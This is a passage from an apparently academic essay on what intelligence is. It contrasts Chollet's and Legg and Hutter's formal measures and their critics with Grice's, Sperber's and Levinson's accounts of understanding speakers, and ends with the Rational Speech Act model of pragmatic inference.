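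Chollet's formula puts theory of mind in the denominator, because he lists it among the kinds of knowledge that people may be born with and wants testers to control for such knowledge. He also keeps language out of the test tasks, because people have to acquire it. A tester could still include conversation in the scope and give it a high value, and a system would then earn credit for adapting quickly to an unfamiliar speaker. But the husband's inborn ability to read intentions would count as a head start, like a chess program's library of openings. Anyone who thinks this ability is the core of general intelligence will object that Chollet controls for what he should be measuring.

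Leaving language out is mostly a strength in a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that the psychologist David Wechsler added nonverbal problems to intelligence tests because he thought the older, verbal ones were unfair to deaf people and to people tested in a foreign language. A measure based on conversation would also be of little use for testing a rat. Their survey does include one project, at the company Artificial Intelligence NV, whose researchers considered communication the basis of intelligence. They proposed to assess machines with methods used to assess children's speech, such as vocabulary size, length of utterance and complexity of grammar, though a child could do well on all of these without understanding what her mother meant.

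Using rewards instead of instructions also mixes up solving a task with learning what the task is, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. A low score could mean that the agent couldn't do what the tester wanted, or that it never found out what that was.

The omission is more serious when the goal is to explain intelligence, but the definitions leave out much more than language. The formulas measure how well an agent performs and, in Chollet's case, how much prior knowledge and experience it needs, but they don't describe how it succeeds. An agent might score highly by searching well on its own or, if people are around, by understanding what they are trying to teach it. The definitions are therefore not evidence against the view that understanding speakers is what makes humans so capable.

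### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter assume a fixed reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes this length, for any string, by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates between the two machines. They acknowledge that a switch could still change which of two agents scores higher, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

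In the example with two environments, a different machine might reverse the complexities, giving the first environment a complexity of 10 and the second a complexity of 3. Agent A would then score about 0.001 and agent B about 0.125, so B would now be ahead by a factor of more than a hundred even though neither agent has changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that there is no limit to how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. In one environment, the agent's first action decides everything. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and the other to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. A suitably chosen reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so an agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and any other scores below 0.001. If the machine's designer makes AIXI's first action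 lead to hell, AIXI scores near the bottom, although it is supposed to score highest. A related construction gives an agent that does nothing a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Excluding such a contrived machine requires a definition of a natural one, which is hard to give. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one by calculating how easily different machines can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring that a machine's programs translate easily into those of a standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard. A ranking that held on many simple machines would still be informative in practice, though it would not be the absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted.

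Some critics object to using such weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that such weighting assumes results from very different environments can be compared and added into one number. Chollet makes the same assumption but lets the tester choose the values $\omega_T$ openly.

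His formula also depends on the choice of language, as the logician Yuri Gurevich shows. In Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, the example is a task whose difficulty is the ratio of a 1-bit program to a 100-bit program, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}001}{1{,}000{,}100} \approx 1$$

and a task with almost no difficulty now has nearly the maximum. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much to Chollet's approach, because he regards the mathematics as inspiration more than foundation. That seems right. The difference between 20 practice games and 180 is plain enough without a theory of program length.

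Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, attributes the problem to both definitions' assumption that intelligence belongs to software apart from its body and surroundings. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the hardware that runs it and $f_3$ the environment, success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, and nobody can predict it from $f_1$ alone. Bennett prefers to assess the whole system, and counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This avoids weighting tasks, but it can't rank a plumber against an accountant if each can do something the other can't.

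### Is efficiency enough?

Gurevich has a more basic doubt about Chollet's definition. He grants that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence, a "sprawling intuitive notion", reduces to it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked in reply what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

Defining intelligence by performance on new tasks could explain the difference between quick and slow learners, which teachers see every day. Chen observes that people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast, not for knowing a lot, and credits Chollet with moving attention from the results of training to the process. It is less clear that learning speed accounts for the range of things an adult can do, since much of that rests on knowledge acquired long ago, perhaps slowly. According to Aguilera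 Briones, a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may also end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Chollet can reply that he promised only a useful definition, but to be useful it has to predict how well systems learn other things.

### Are people general at all?

Both definitions assume that intelligence can be general, which Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and neural network pioneer, denies. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun and three co-authors published two months later, argues that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that we overlook other tasks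 because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him easily.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject both formal definitions as goals for AI. They consider Legg and Hutter's infeasible because a system with finite resources can't be good at every computable task. They base this partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no single learning method works best for every problem. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They propose to aim instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns new skills. They expect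 specialized systems to perform best, and doubt that one system will ever be best at both predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the point about the theorem in 2007. It applies when all environments count equally, but they give environments different weights. A scale can also be useful even if nobody can reach the top of it. The objection to Chollet is mostly about the word "general", which doesn't have to mean "covering everything". Goldfeder and colleagues' replacement for his definition is very close to it, as they say themselves. The main differences are that they drop the word "general" and the comparison with humans. They also leave open which tasks count as useful, a question Chollet leaves to the tester.

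Before the paper appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun's remarks by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reports. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argues that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

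Their argument is better here, because a cheap laptop could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, so this ability can't be what sets human intelligence apart. Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Carlsen's results measure how well he plays a game that other people invented, and a score on a fixed set of tasks would not count their inventing it, except where doing so happened to earn them a reward.

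## Intelligence as working out what a speaker means

In an essay in the volume *What is Intelligence?*, Sperber distinguishes three reasons for thinking that verbal communication reveals human intelligence. The first is that what people say may show how well they think. The second is that language makes individuals cleverer by letting each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Carlsen, for example, could learn the rules of chess from other people instead of having to invent the game. The third, and the only one Sperber's own argument relies on, is that people understand one another at all, however dull the conversation. This would be unimpressive if understanding required only knowledge of the language, so his argument needs an account of what else it requires, beginning with Grice.

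### What it takes to mean something

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began by distinguishing two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But the rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted, because somebody means something by them. Grice wanted to know what this second kind of meaning involves.

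Grice first suggested that a person means something by trying to make somebody else believe it, but this isn't enough, even when the intention is open. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder is trying to make the detective believe something, but he hasn't told the detective anything. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, she could see that he wanted her to know John was dead. He still didn't tell her so, because the head was enough to show it.

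Grice found the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he realises that the man is trying to inform him rather than just doodling. So Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in a hearer "by means of the recognition of this intention". The effect can also be an action, as when a policeman waves at a car to make it stop. If he stopped the car by standing in front of it, he wouldn't mean anything by standing there.

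An utterance in this sense doesn't need words. In *Interactional Foundations of Language* (2019), the linguist Stephen Levinson imagines sitting across a seminar table from a colleague who has cappuccino foam on her upper lip. He vigorously wipes his own upper lip, and she works out that there is something on hers by asking herself why else he would be doing that.

Grice was analysing meaning and made no claim about intelligence. He denied wanting to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Philosophers have since produced many counterexamples to his definition and improved versions of it. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, thinks they should stop looking for a perfect definition and study the mental processes instead. He describes recognising a speaker's intention as an advanced form of mind-reading, in which the hearer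 infers the intention that best explains the utterance. His theory descends from Grice's, but it gives planning and language the same importance as mind-reading in the human ability to communicate. For example, someone who says "buy me a drink" is carrying out one step of a plan to get a drink.

### Why decoding is not enough

Sperber connects Grice's idea with intelligence, although he doubts that intelligence has a satisfactory definition. He compares it to beauty, which is a property of many things and has no location of its own in the brain. He thinks typical cases are easy enough to describe. They involve creative reasoning, in which someone combines different pieces of information to reach a new conclusion. An automatic reaction to a stimulus hardly counts as intelligent.

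Sperber argues that, by this standard, communication would show no intelligence if language were a code, as is usually assumed. The speaker would turn a thought into sounds, and the hearer would turn the sounds back into the thought, much as a telegraph operator turns two long beeps into the letter M. The operator doesn't infer the letter as a conclusion from a premise, and if he were creative he would get the message wrong. Since language can't both be a code and prove our intelligence through conversation, Sperber rejects the idea that it is a code.

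He uses the sentence "It's late" to argue that words never fully encode a thought. When Peter asks when the train arrives and Mary answers "It's late!", she seems to be talking about the train. But suppose she has just said that she is tired and wants to go home, and that they don't even know whether Johnny will be on the train. If she then follows "It's late!" with "Forget the train!", "it" refers to nothing and she is talking about the time of night. Even if she does mean the train, "late" could mean that it is delayed or that it runs late in the day, as the late train to Cambridge does even when it is on time.

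Sperber then removes these uncertainties, and the meaning still varies. Three people at Cambridge station are waiting for the same train, due at 5:25. At 5:21 Peter, who believes the worst of British Railways, says that no doubt it's late again. At 5:24 Mary hears it coming, calls Peter a real seer and agrees that indeed it's late. The train stops at 5:26, and a railway controller with a stopwatch says sternly, "It's late!" Peter uses "late" loosely, Mary uses it ironically, and the controller uses it so strictly that he counts a single minute.

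Sperber argues that adding rules about context to the code, such as a rule that "it" refers to the last thing mentioned, would not be enough, because nobody gives the hearer the context to which he could apply them. Peter has to work out for himself that Mary's remark about being tired bears on her answer and that many other facts about the evening do not, so finding the relevant context is part of interpreting the remark. Winograd and Flores had raised a similar difficulty about problem-solving programs, which could begin to search only after somebody had decided what mattered.

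The examples are strong evidence that understanding involves inference, but they don't show that the inference is difficult. A hearer who always took the first sensible reading might do well most of the time. Sperber agrees, and treats this as the simplest of three strategies.

### Three strategies for the same remark

The strategies come from relevance theory, which Sperber developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. They call information relevant to a person if he can combine it with what he already knows to draw conclusions that he couldn't have drawn otherwise. Information is more relevant the more it adds and the less effort it takes to process. Anyone who speaks is asking for attention and so implies that she has something worth attending to. The hearer can therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that passes a test, which is different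 for each strategy.

Carol and John are at a party, and Carol says "It's late." If John is what Sperber calls a naive optimist, he assumes that she is well-meaning and competent, and he stops at the first interpretation that is relevant enough to him. He remembers what time they promised the babysitter they would be back, and that the sitter might not come again if they broke the promise. He concludes that Carol means it is time to go home. There is no logical reason why the easiest relevant interpretation should be the right one, but a competent and well-meaning speaker will have chosen her words to make the right one come easily.

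This goes wrong if John has been worrying about a delivery due that day. The first relevant interpretation to occur to him is that the delivery is late, although Carol knows nothing about his worry. Young children often make this kind of mistake because they assume that other people are talking about whatever is on their own minds. A cautious optimist avoids it by stopping at the first interpretation that Carol *might have thought* would be relevant enough to him, which rules out the delivery. The naive optimist only reaches a conclusion about Carol's mind, while the cautious one also uses what he believes about her mind as a premise.

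Neither can cope with a lie. Suppose the babysitter usually leaves at midnight, but Carol has asked her to stay until one. At half past eleven Carol is bored and John is enjoying himself. She says "It's late", expecting him to think they have to get back for the babysitter and not realising that he knows about the new arrangement. If John were a cautious optimist, he would reject the correct interpretation, because he would assume that Carol meant well and so couldn't want him to believe something she knew to be false. He would look for some other schedule by which it was late, and would never notice that she was deceiving him.

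With the sophisticated strategy, John assumes only that Carol wants to *seem* well-meaning and competent. He stops at the first interpretation that Carol might have thought he would find relevant enough. That is the one about the babysitter, so he understands what she means but doesn't believe it.

According to Sperber, this strategy depends on recognising that Carol is trying to communicate. If she pretended to fall asleep, John might decide that it was time to go without ever suspecting that she wanted him to. If she openly mimes falling asleep, or says "It's late", she is giving him evidence of what she wants him to believe. Sperber distinguishes her intention that John should believe something from her further intention that he should know about the first one. The thoughts that result have up to four levels, which one can count by the states of mind in each:

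1. Carol's first aim is that John should *believe* they ought to leave.
2. John can recognise this aim by thinking, "She *intends* me to *believe* we ought to leave."
3. Carol's further aim is that John should *know* that she *intends* him to *believe* it.
4. John can recognise this too, by thinking, "She *intends* me to *know* that she *intends* me to *believe* it."

Sperber concludes that a fully competent hearer can form thoughts of at least the fourth level, and that irony and reported speech require higher levels still. But he accepts that in conversation among friends who know each other well, the optimistic strategies usually suffice and the higher levels may play no part.

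Even the lie may not require the higher levels. John could detect Carol's lie by thinking, "She wants me to think the babysitter is waiting", which stays close to the second level. Sperber needs the higher levels to explain why John is entitled to assume that Carol wanted her remark to seem relevant. But John might have learned from experience that people who speak to him usually want their remarks to seem relevant. Sperber's examples show what a hearer could work out, but finding out what hearers actually work out would take experiments.

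In 1994, computers were getting close to recognising which words a person had spoken. Sperber called this a remarkable achievement, but thought that recognising the speaker's intentions required far more intelligence than anyone had yet given a computer. He didn't say that no machine could ever do it.

Of the three strengths of claim, Sperber's is that understanding is a sign of intelligence, and a good one because understanding is itself an intelligent activity. He doesn't claim that it is the core of general intelligence. He calls it intelligent because it involves creative reasoning towards new conclusions, a standard that Newell and Simon could have accepted.

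### The interaction engine

In *Interactional biases in human thinking*, Levinson (1995) makes the bolder claim that "it is interactional intelligence that made language possible as a means of communication". On this view, our ancestors began to interact in a specially human way before they acquired language, whereas most people would expect language to have come first. The biases in his title are habits of mind that suit conversation and that people carry over into their thinking about other things. For example, someone used to looking for the point of every remark may also look for a point in events that have none.

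He also argued that reading intentions ought to be impossible. Logic leads from premises to conclusions, but an observer sees only the action, which is the conclusion, and must work back to the beliefs and wishes behind it. Any number of these could have produced the same action. Experience helps with common actions, such as raising a fork to one's mouth, but it misleads when a cough is a warning or a bow is ironic, because most coughs are not warnings and most bows are sincere.

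Levinson's solution draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people who can't communicate will each get \$1,000 if they think of the same number. They can easily do better than chance, because each is likely to expect the other to find 1,000 the obvious choice. Each has to imagine how the situation looks to the other, who is doing the same. In conversation the speaker makes this easier by choosing words or a gesture that this particular hearer can interpret. So the hearer is solving a problem that the speaker designed for him to solve. The man who finally made sense of the tea-ceremony puzzle relied on a similar assumption about its author.

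In *On the Human "Interaction Engine"* (2006), Levinson arranges these abilities in three levels. The lowest is attributing goals to others, which is all an antelope needs to do to deal with a tiger. The second is simulating another mind that is simulating one's own, which people need in order to cooperate. The third is having intentions of the kind Grice described, and Levinson thinks language evolved on this foundation. These abilities, together with practices such as taking turns and correcting misunderstandings, make up what he calls the interaction engine. He thinks of the engine as something evolution put together from whatever was available, like a moving sculpture made of bric-a-brac, rather than as a single mental organ or gene.

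Levinson's most vivid evidence is a conversation on Rossel Island, off Papua New Guinea, with a deaf man of about twenty-eight. The man lived three hours' walk from any other deaf person and had never had a conventional sign language, so he used signs of his own. When he approached Levinson and began signing, Levinson thought he could follow a story about a neighbour who was dying of cancer, her futile trip to the mainland for treatment and her daughters' visits. Levinson kept gesturing back what he had understood, and the man corrected him. When Levinson's hosts returned and translated, much of what he had inferred was right. They also explained a part about a god who punishes sorcery, whom the man had mimed as an eagle.

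This is one anecdote, and Levinson knew a little about the village, but laboratory experiments provide similar evidence. In *Interactional Foundations of Language*, Levinson describes a game in which partners had to coordinate without language while the experimenters changed the materials too quickly for fixed symbols to develop. The players still managed to communicate.

He finds further evidence in the speed of ordinary talk. The gap between speakers' turns is typically about 200 milliseconds, but planning a single word takes about 600 and planning a clause takes 1,000 or more. A listener must therefore start preparing a reply while the other person is still speaking, which means guessing early whether "What are you doing tonight?" is a request for information or the start of an invitation. Speech itself is slow, though. According to the abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics'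 *Stephen C. Levinson*, Levinson's *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* (2024) treats the methods of pragmatics as tricks for getting around this bottleneck by meaning more than one says.

The world's 7,000 or so languages differ enormously in their sounds and grammar, but a comparison of ten languages from five continents found only minor differences in the timing of turns. A study of a dozen languages found that people everywhere correct misunderstandings in similar ways. Levinson takes these similarities as evidence that the ability to interact comes first and that children use it to learn whichever language is spoken around them. He admits that people everywhere face the same problems in conversation and could have found the same solutions, but he argues that this doesn't explain everything. For example, people who use sign languages take turns just as speakers do, although watching and signing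 don't interfere with each other.

Conversation also requires people to manage subgoals, as some puzzles do. A customer asks for some Marlboros, the shopkeeper asks "10 or 20?", and the shopkeeper responds to the request only after the customer answers. He has to keep one task in mind while dealing with another, like someone playing the Tower of Hanoi. Levinson reports that such nesting goes far deeper in conversation than in grammar. People may have learned to manage subgoals by talking to each other, or they may already have had a general ability to plan and used it in conversation, as Harris's account would suggest. The resemblance between conversation and puzzles doesn't by itself favour either explanation.

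In *The Interaction Engine* (2025), Levinson argues that our ability to interact with one another gave rise to language, cooperation and our capacity for culture. He starts from the possibility of communicating without a shared code and looks there for the source of everything that distinguishes us from other primates. His evidence is strongest for language. How far the same ability explains *general* intelligence depends on how much of human versatility comes from language and culture, which is partly a question about other apes. Levinson can't easily claim that the ability is also part of general intelligence, because he treats it as distinct from reasoning and cites people who are good at one and poor at the other.

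### An ability that nearly everyone has

Children understand their parents long before they can do algebra, and adults who score modestly on intelligence tests routinely follow hints, jokes and excuses. If understanding speakers is so easy, it seems unlikely to be the highest form of intelligence.

But a task can be easy for people without being simple. People can see a cup on a cluttered table without effort, yet engineers needed decades to build machines that could do it reliably. Newell and Simon, who belong to the puzzle tradition, admired the chess grandmaster because she finds a good move without looking at a million bad ones. A hearer who goes straight to the right interpretation, out of the countless things a speaker could have meant, deserves credit for the same reason, and the ease of doing so may be a result of intelligence.

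This answers the objection, but it doesn't yet show that understanding is intelligent, since few people would call seeing a cup the height of intelligence either. Sperber needs to say how understanding differs from seeing, and his best answer is that interpreting a remark can draw on anything the hearer knows, including what babysitters do when parents break their promises. He also denies that automatic reactions are intelligent, yet says that people can no more help attributing intentions than they can help blinking. These claims are compatible if only the attempt to find a meaning is automatic. John can't help looking for a meaning in Carol's words, but the meaning he finds depends on what he knows about her, the babysitter and the delivery.

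Sperber thinks that at some stage children probably don't get beyond the second of his four levels, so some of their success comes from doing an easier version of the task. His account still requires them to attribute intentions before they can talk, and he noted that much of the research at the time assumed the opposite order. Levinson cites one-year-olds who point to the place where a missing object used to be. This is suggestive, but a child who points may want the object without thinking about what the adult believes.

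The objection still rules out using the theory to explain why some people are much better than others at mathematics. If nearly everyone understands speakers about equally well, this ability could only explain something people have in common.

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes gave two ways to tell a human being from a machine that looked like one. First, the machine might utter words, or even cry out when touched, but it could never arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others. Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He added that people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood, as the man on Rossel Island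 did.

Descartes's second test is very close to the idea of intelligence as success at novel problems. He saw no conflict between the two tests because he regarded both as signs of a rational soul. He didn't say that reason consists in conversation. He also wasn't much concerned with how a hearer works out what a speaker means, since his test requires only an appropriate reply. Chatbots have since refuted his prediction that no machine could hold a conversation, but conversation may still be evidence of a person's reason.

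### Can anyone think without interpreting others?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further than any of these writers, arguing in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. On this view, intelligence requires interpreting speech.

Davidson's argument starts from the idea that nobody can have a belief without understanding what a belief is, including that it might be false. In a later essay, *Rational Animals* (1982), he imagined believing that he had a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He would be surprised, and on his account surprise involves realising that his belief was wrong. To realise this, he needs the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what he thinks. Davidson held that people get this idea from communication, when two of them respond to the same object and to each other and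 find that they can disagree about it. He compared this to working out how far away something is, which requires seeing it from more than one place.

One can object to the argument's first step. A dog that has chased a cat up a tree and is barking at the trunk seems to believe that the cat is up there. Davidson asked whether the dog believes that the cat is in the oak or in the oldest tree in sight. He saw no basis for choosing between such descriptions unless the dog had many other beliefs, which he doubted a dog could have. But the dog may have a belief that doesn't exactly match any of our sentences.

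The last step is weaker still, as Davidson recognised. He admitted that he didn't know how to show that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth, but he couldn't think of another. Another possible source, drawn from the puzzle tradition, is a failed plan. A solver working alone tries a plan, sees it fail, and learns that things were not as she supposed. Davidson would reply that she can't see the failure as *her mistake* unless she already has the concept of a false belief. Even if she can't, that doesn't explain why she could acquire the concept from a person who contradicts her but not from a plan that keeps failing.

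Supporters of the rival view can't simply add Davidson's argument to Sperber's and Levinson's. Sperber and Levinson both need creatures, whether infants or our distant ancestors, that attribute intentions to one another before they have a language. If Davidson is right, such creatures have no thoughts, including thoughts about other minds. He could count pointing and miming as speech, which would bring him close to Levinson, but he would then have to explain why a dog that begs at the table isn't speaking too.

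Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it shows only that interpretation is a condition of all thinking, good or bad. A person who solves the river puzzle and a person who gives up on it both meet that condition, so the condition can't explain why only one of them succeeds.

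## Is understanding a speaker itself problem solving?

Someone who defines general intelligence as solving novel problems can accept everything Sperber and Levinson say about how much a hearer has to work out, and reply that the hearer is solving a problem. He is using the words and the situation as clues to find the intention that best explains them. If he does this with the same ability that people use to solve the river puzzle, understanding speakers is one of many uses of general intelligence, and the rival view becomes part of the problem-solving view. Psychologists have a mathematical model of a hearer who reasons this way, and it predicts people's behavior fairly well.

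### Reasoning backwards from the words

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model develops Grice's idea that talking is a kind of rational action. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate the model with three faces. One has only glasses, one has glasses and a hat, and one has neither. One of them is Alice's friend, and she tells Bob, "My friend has glasses." Bob knows that she could otherwise only have said, "My friend has a hat." Most people think she means the face with glasses and no hat, although her sentence is equally true of the face with both.

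The model starts with a literal listener, who believes what the sentence says and nothing more. Let $G$ be the face with only glasses and $GH$ the face with glasses and a hat. If every face was equally likely to begin with, the literal listener divides his belief equally among the faces that fit the words:

$$P_{Lit}(G \mid \text{glasses}) = P_{Lit}(GH \mid \text{glasses}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad P_{Lit}(GH \mid \text{hat}) = 1$$

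The model then adds a speaker, who chooses an utterance $u$ by how well it would inform this listener about the true state of affairs, $w$:

$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto P_{Lit}(w \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

The rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly she prefers the more informative words. Take $\alpha = 1$. If her friend is $G$, "hat" would be false, so she says "glasses" with probability 1. If her friend is $GH$, both sentences are true, but "hat" would leave the literal listener certain and "glasses" would leave him in two minds. She therefore says "glasses" with probability

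$$P_S(\text{glasses} \mid GH) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Bob, the pragmatic listener, reasons backwards about this speaker. He uses Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it was beforehand and by how likely it made the words he heard:

$$P_L(G \mid \text{glasses}) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

If the speaker prefers informative sentences more strongly, with $\alpha = 2$, the 1/3 becomes 1/5 and Bob's confidence rises to 5/6. Part of the effect requires hardly any cleverness, since a speaker who picked at random among true sentences would bring Bob to 2/3. Bob's prior beliefs also matter. If he had ruled out the bare face and was 90% sure that Alice's friend was the one with the hat, then with the original 1/3, hearing "glasses" would raise his confidence in $G$ to only 1/4.

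In early tests of the model, people looked at sets of geometric shapes online and divided \$100 in bets among the possible answers. Some bet on which word a speaker would choose and others on which shape a speaker meant. Goodman and Frank report that the model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets in both cases. A close replication gave the same result, but the model fit less closely in a study of more complex spatial descriptions. Listeners also drew weaker conclusions from a speaker's failure to send the more informative message when that message was expensive or slow to type, as an extended version of the model predicts.

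However, people don't carry the reasoning very far. In several experiments, participants did no better than chance when the answer depended on a further round of "she thinks that I think". A later study with a more complex task found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of its participants.

The inference doesn't need words. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed people a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a toy of kind A, and the other held an A and a B. The animal turned to the second table, and people had to decide which toy it wanted. If it had wanted an A, it could have turned to the table that held only an A, so it probably wanted the B. People chose the B about 80% of the time, whether the animal asked for the toy by a made-up name, pointed in silence or just looked. Guessing would have given 50%. The arithmetic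 is the same as for the faces, with the second table in place of "glasses", so the basic model predicts 75% if $\alpha$ is 1 and 83% if it is 2. That is encouraging, although a model with an adjustable parameter should be able to match a single number.

Bohn and Frank also found that people took account of what the animal knew. When a barrier hid the other table from the animal, people chose the B 51% of the time, compared with 67% without a barrier in the same experiment. In three further experiments, they chose it 74 to 80% of the time if the animal had turned on purpose, and 53 to 64% if it had not. So they were reasoning about the animal's choice, not just responding to its movement. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) had already proposed the same kind of model for how people infer goals from ordinary actions. In this model, the observer assumes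 that the other person plans sensibly, then works back from the action to the goal. On this evidence, understanding a remark looks like a special case of understanding what people are trying to do.

### Who draws up the list?

These equations specify what Bob should conclude, but not the steps he takes to get there. *Communicative Intentions and Conversational Processes in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue* (Stone, 2002) comes closer to describing those steps. It treats understanding as constraint satisfaction, a standard AI method for finding an answer that meets several conditions at once, as in a crossword. An interpretation has to fit the grammar, the situation and the purpose of the conversation.

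Stone's example is a cook who says "Now pass me the cake mix" when there are two packages in the kitchen. If the cook has been asking for help only with things out of reach, just one package fits the request. If the cook needs help with everything, both fit, and the request is ambiguous. In an experiment by Hanna and Tanenhaus that Stone describes, people understood the request this way. Stone wrote a program that interprets it as they did, though he leaves open how the brain does so.

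Both accounts start after somebody has listed the possibilities. Bob has three faces and two sentences to consider, and the cook's helper has two packages. But at a dinner party, nobody lists the things a wife might mean by "It's late" or the other things she might have said. Winograd and Flores complained that search can't begin until someone has defined the space to search, and RSA is open to the same complaint.

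Goodman and Frank discuss evidence from children that shows how much the list matters. In one experiment, most five-year-olds agreed that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. An adult would object that the speaker should have said "all". Yet three-year-olds do quite well in games like the one with the faces, where they can see every object the speaker might mean. One explanation is that the older children could do the reasoning but didn't think of "all" as the alternative to "some". If so, even three-year-olds can make the inference once someone else has framed the problem by showing them the alternatives.

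### A mechanism just for comprehension

Sperber and Wilson (2002) argue in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* that general reasoning about people's goals can't bridge this gap. When a man fills a kettle, an observer can ask what effects this will have, pick out one that he would want, and conclude that he intends to make tea. They argue that this method usually fails for speech, because the effect a speaker wants is for the hearer to recognise what she means, so he can't identify the effect first and infer the intention from it. He also can't go through the possible meanings one by one, because people can say so much more than they can do. At any moment a person is likely to take only a few actions, but most of what people say, apart from stock remarks like "Nice day, isn't it?", is new to the hearer.

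They conclude that people have a comprehension module, a mental mechanism that evolved only for understanding speakers and works quickly and unconsciously. They think infants have a similar mechanism for going directly from the direction of someone's gaze to what that person sees. The comprehension module relies on a regularity found only in communication, which is that speakers implicitly promise to be relevant. Sperber's three strategies rely on the same promise, and the module, like them, stops at the first interpretation that is good enough.

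For example, Peter asks whether he and Mary can trust John to defend the Linguistics Department's interests in the University Council, and Mary replies, "John is a soldier!" Peter's question has made him think of trust and obedience, so the word "soldier" first brings to mind that John does his duty, follows orders and identifies with the goals of his team. Peter stops there, without considering that John might be in the army. If he had asked what John does for a living, the same answer would have made him think of the army first.

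This process takes much less work than the one in RSA, in which the listener weighs every candidate, but it is still a search. Peter generates candidates, tests them in an order set by a rule of thumb, and stops when one is good enough. Newell and Simon would call that heuristic search. Sperber and Wilson deny that a general ability carries it out. They point out that taking the easiest interpretation is rational only in communication, where a speaker has tried to make it the right one. A doctor can't assume that the easiest diagnosis is right, because nobody arranged the symptoms to make it so.

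Sperber and Wilson draw part of their evidence from children. Two-year-olds understand much of what people say, yet they fail tests in which they must predict where someone with a false belief will look for an object. Sperber and Wilson find it hard to believe that such children handle the several levels of intention in communication by general mind-reading alone. This argument assumes that two-year-olds represent those levels. If they can follow simple remarks without doing so, we can explain their understanding without a module.

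Even a real module might come from practice. Sperber and Wilson use "module" loosely, for any mechanism that handles one kind of task on its own, and they accept that people can acquire one by learning to read or becoming expert at chess. Grandmasters can assess a position quickly because they once worked through such problems slowly, and people might learn to understand hints in the same way. Sperber and Wilson think the comprehension module is innate, but the speed at which adults understand speakers isn't evidence that it is.

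### Answers that depend on another person

Levinson's argument that reading intentions ought to be impossible raises a further difficulty for the reduction. The same behaviour could come from more than one intention, so recovering the intention is what mathematicians call an inverse problem, and solving it takes extra assumptions. RSA partly resolves the difficulty by expressing these assumptions as probabilities, which make it possible to identify the most likely intention without proving that the others are impossible.

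It answers him less well on where the assumptions come from. Levinson gives the example of a man who appears to smooth down his hair. He may be tidying it, or he may be telling the woman opposite him that her hair is standing up. If she went by how often people smooth their hair for each reason, she would always choose the first reading. To reach the second, she has to see that he expects her to wonder why he is doing it while looking at her. He also has to expect that she will see this, and the regress has no obvious end.

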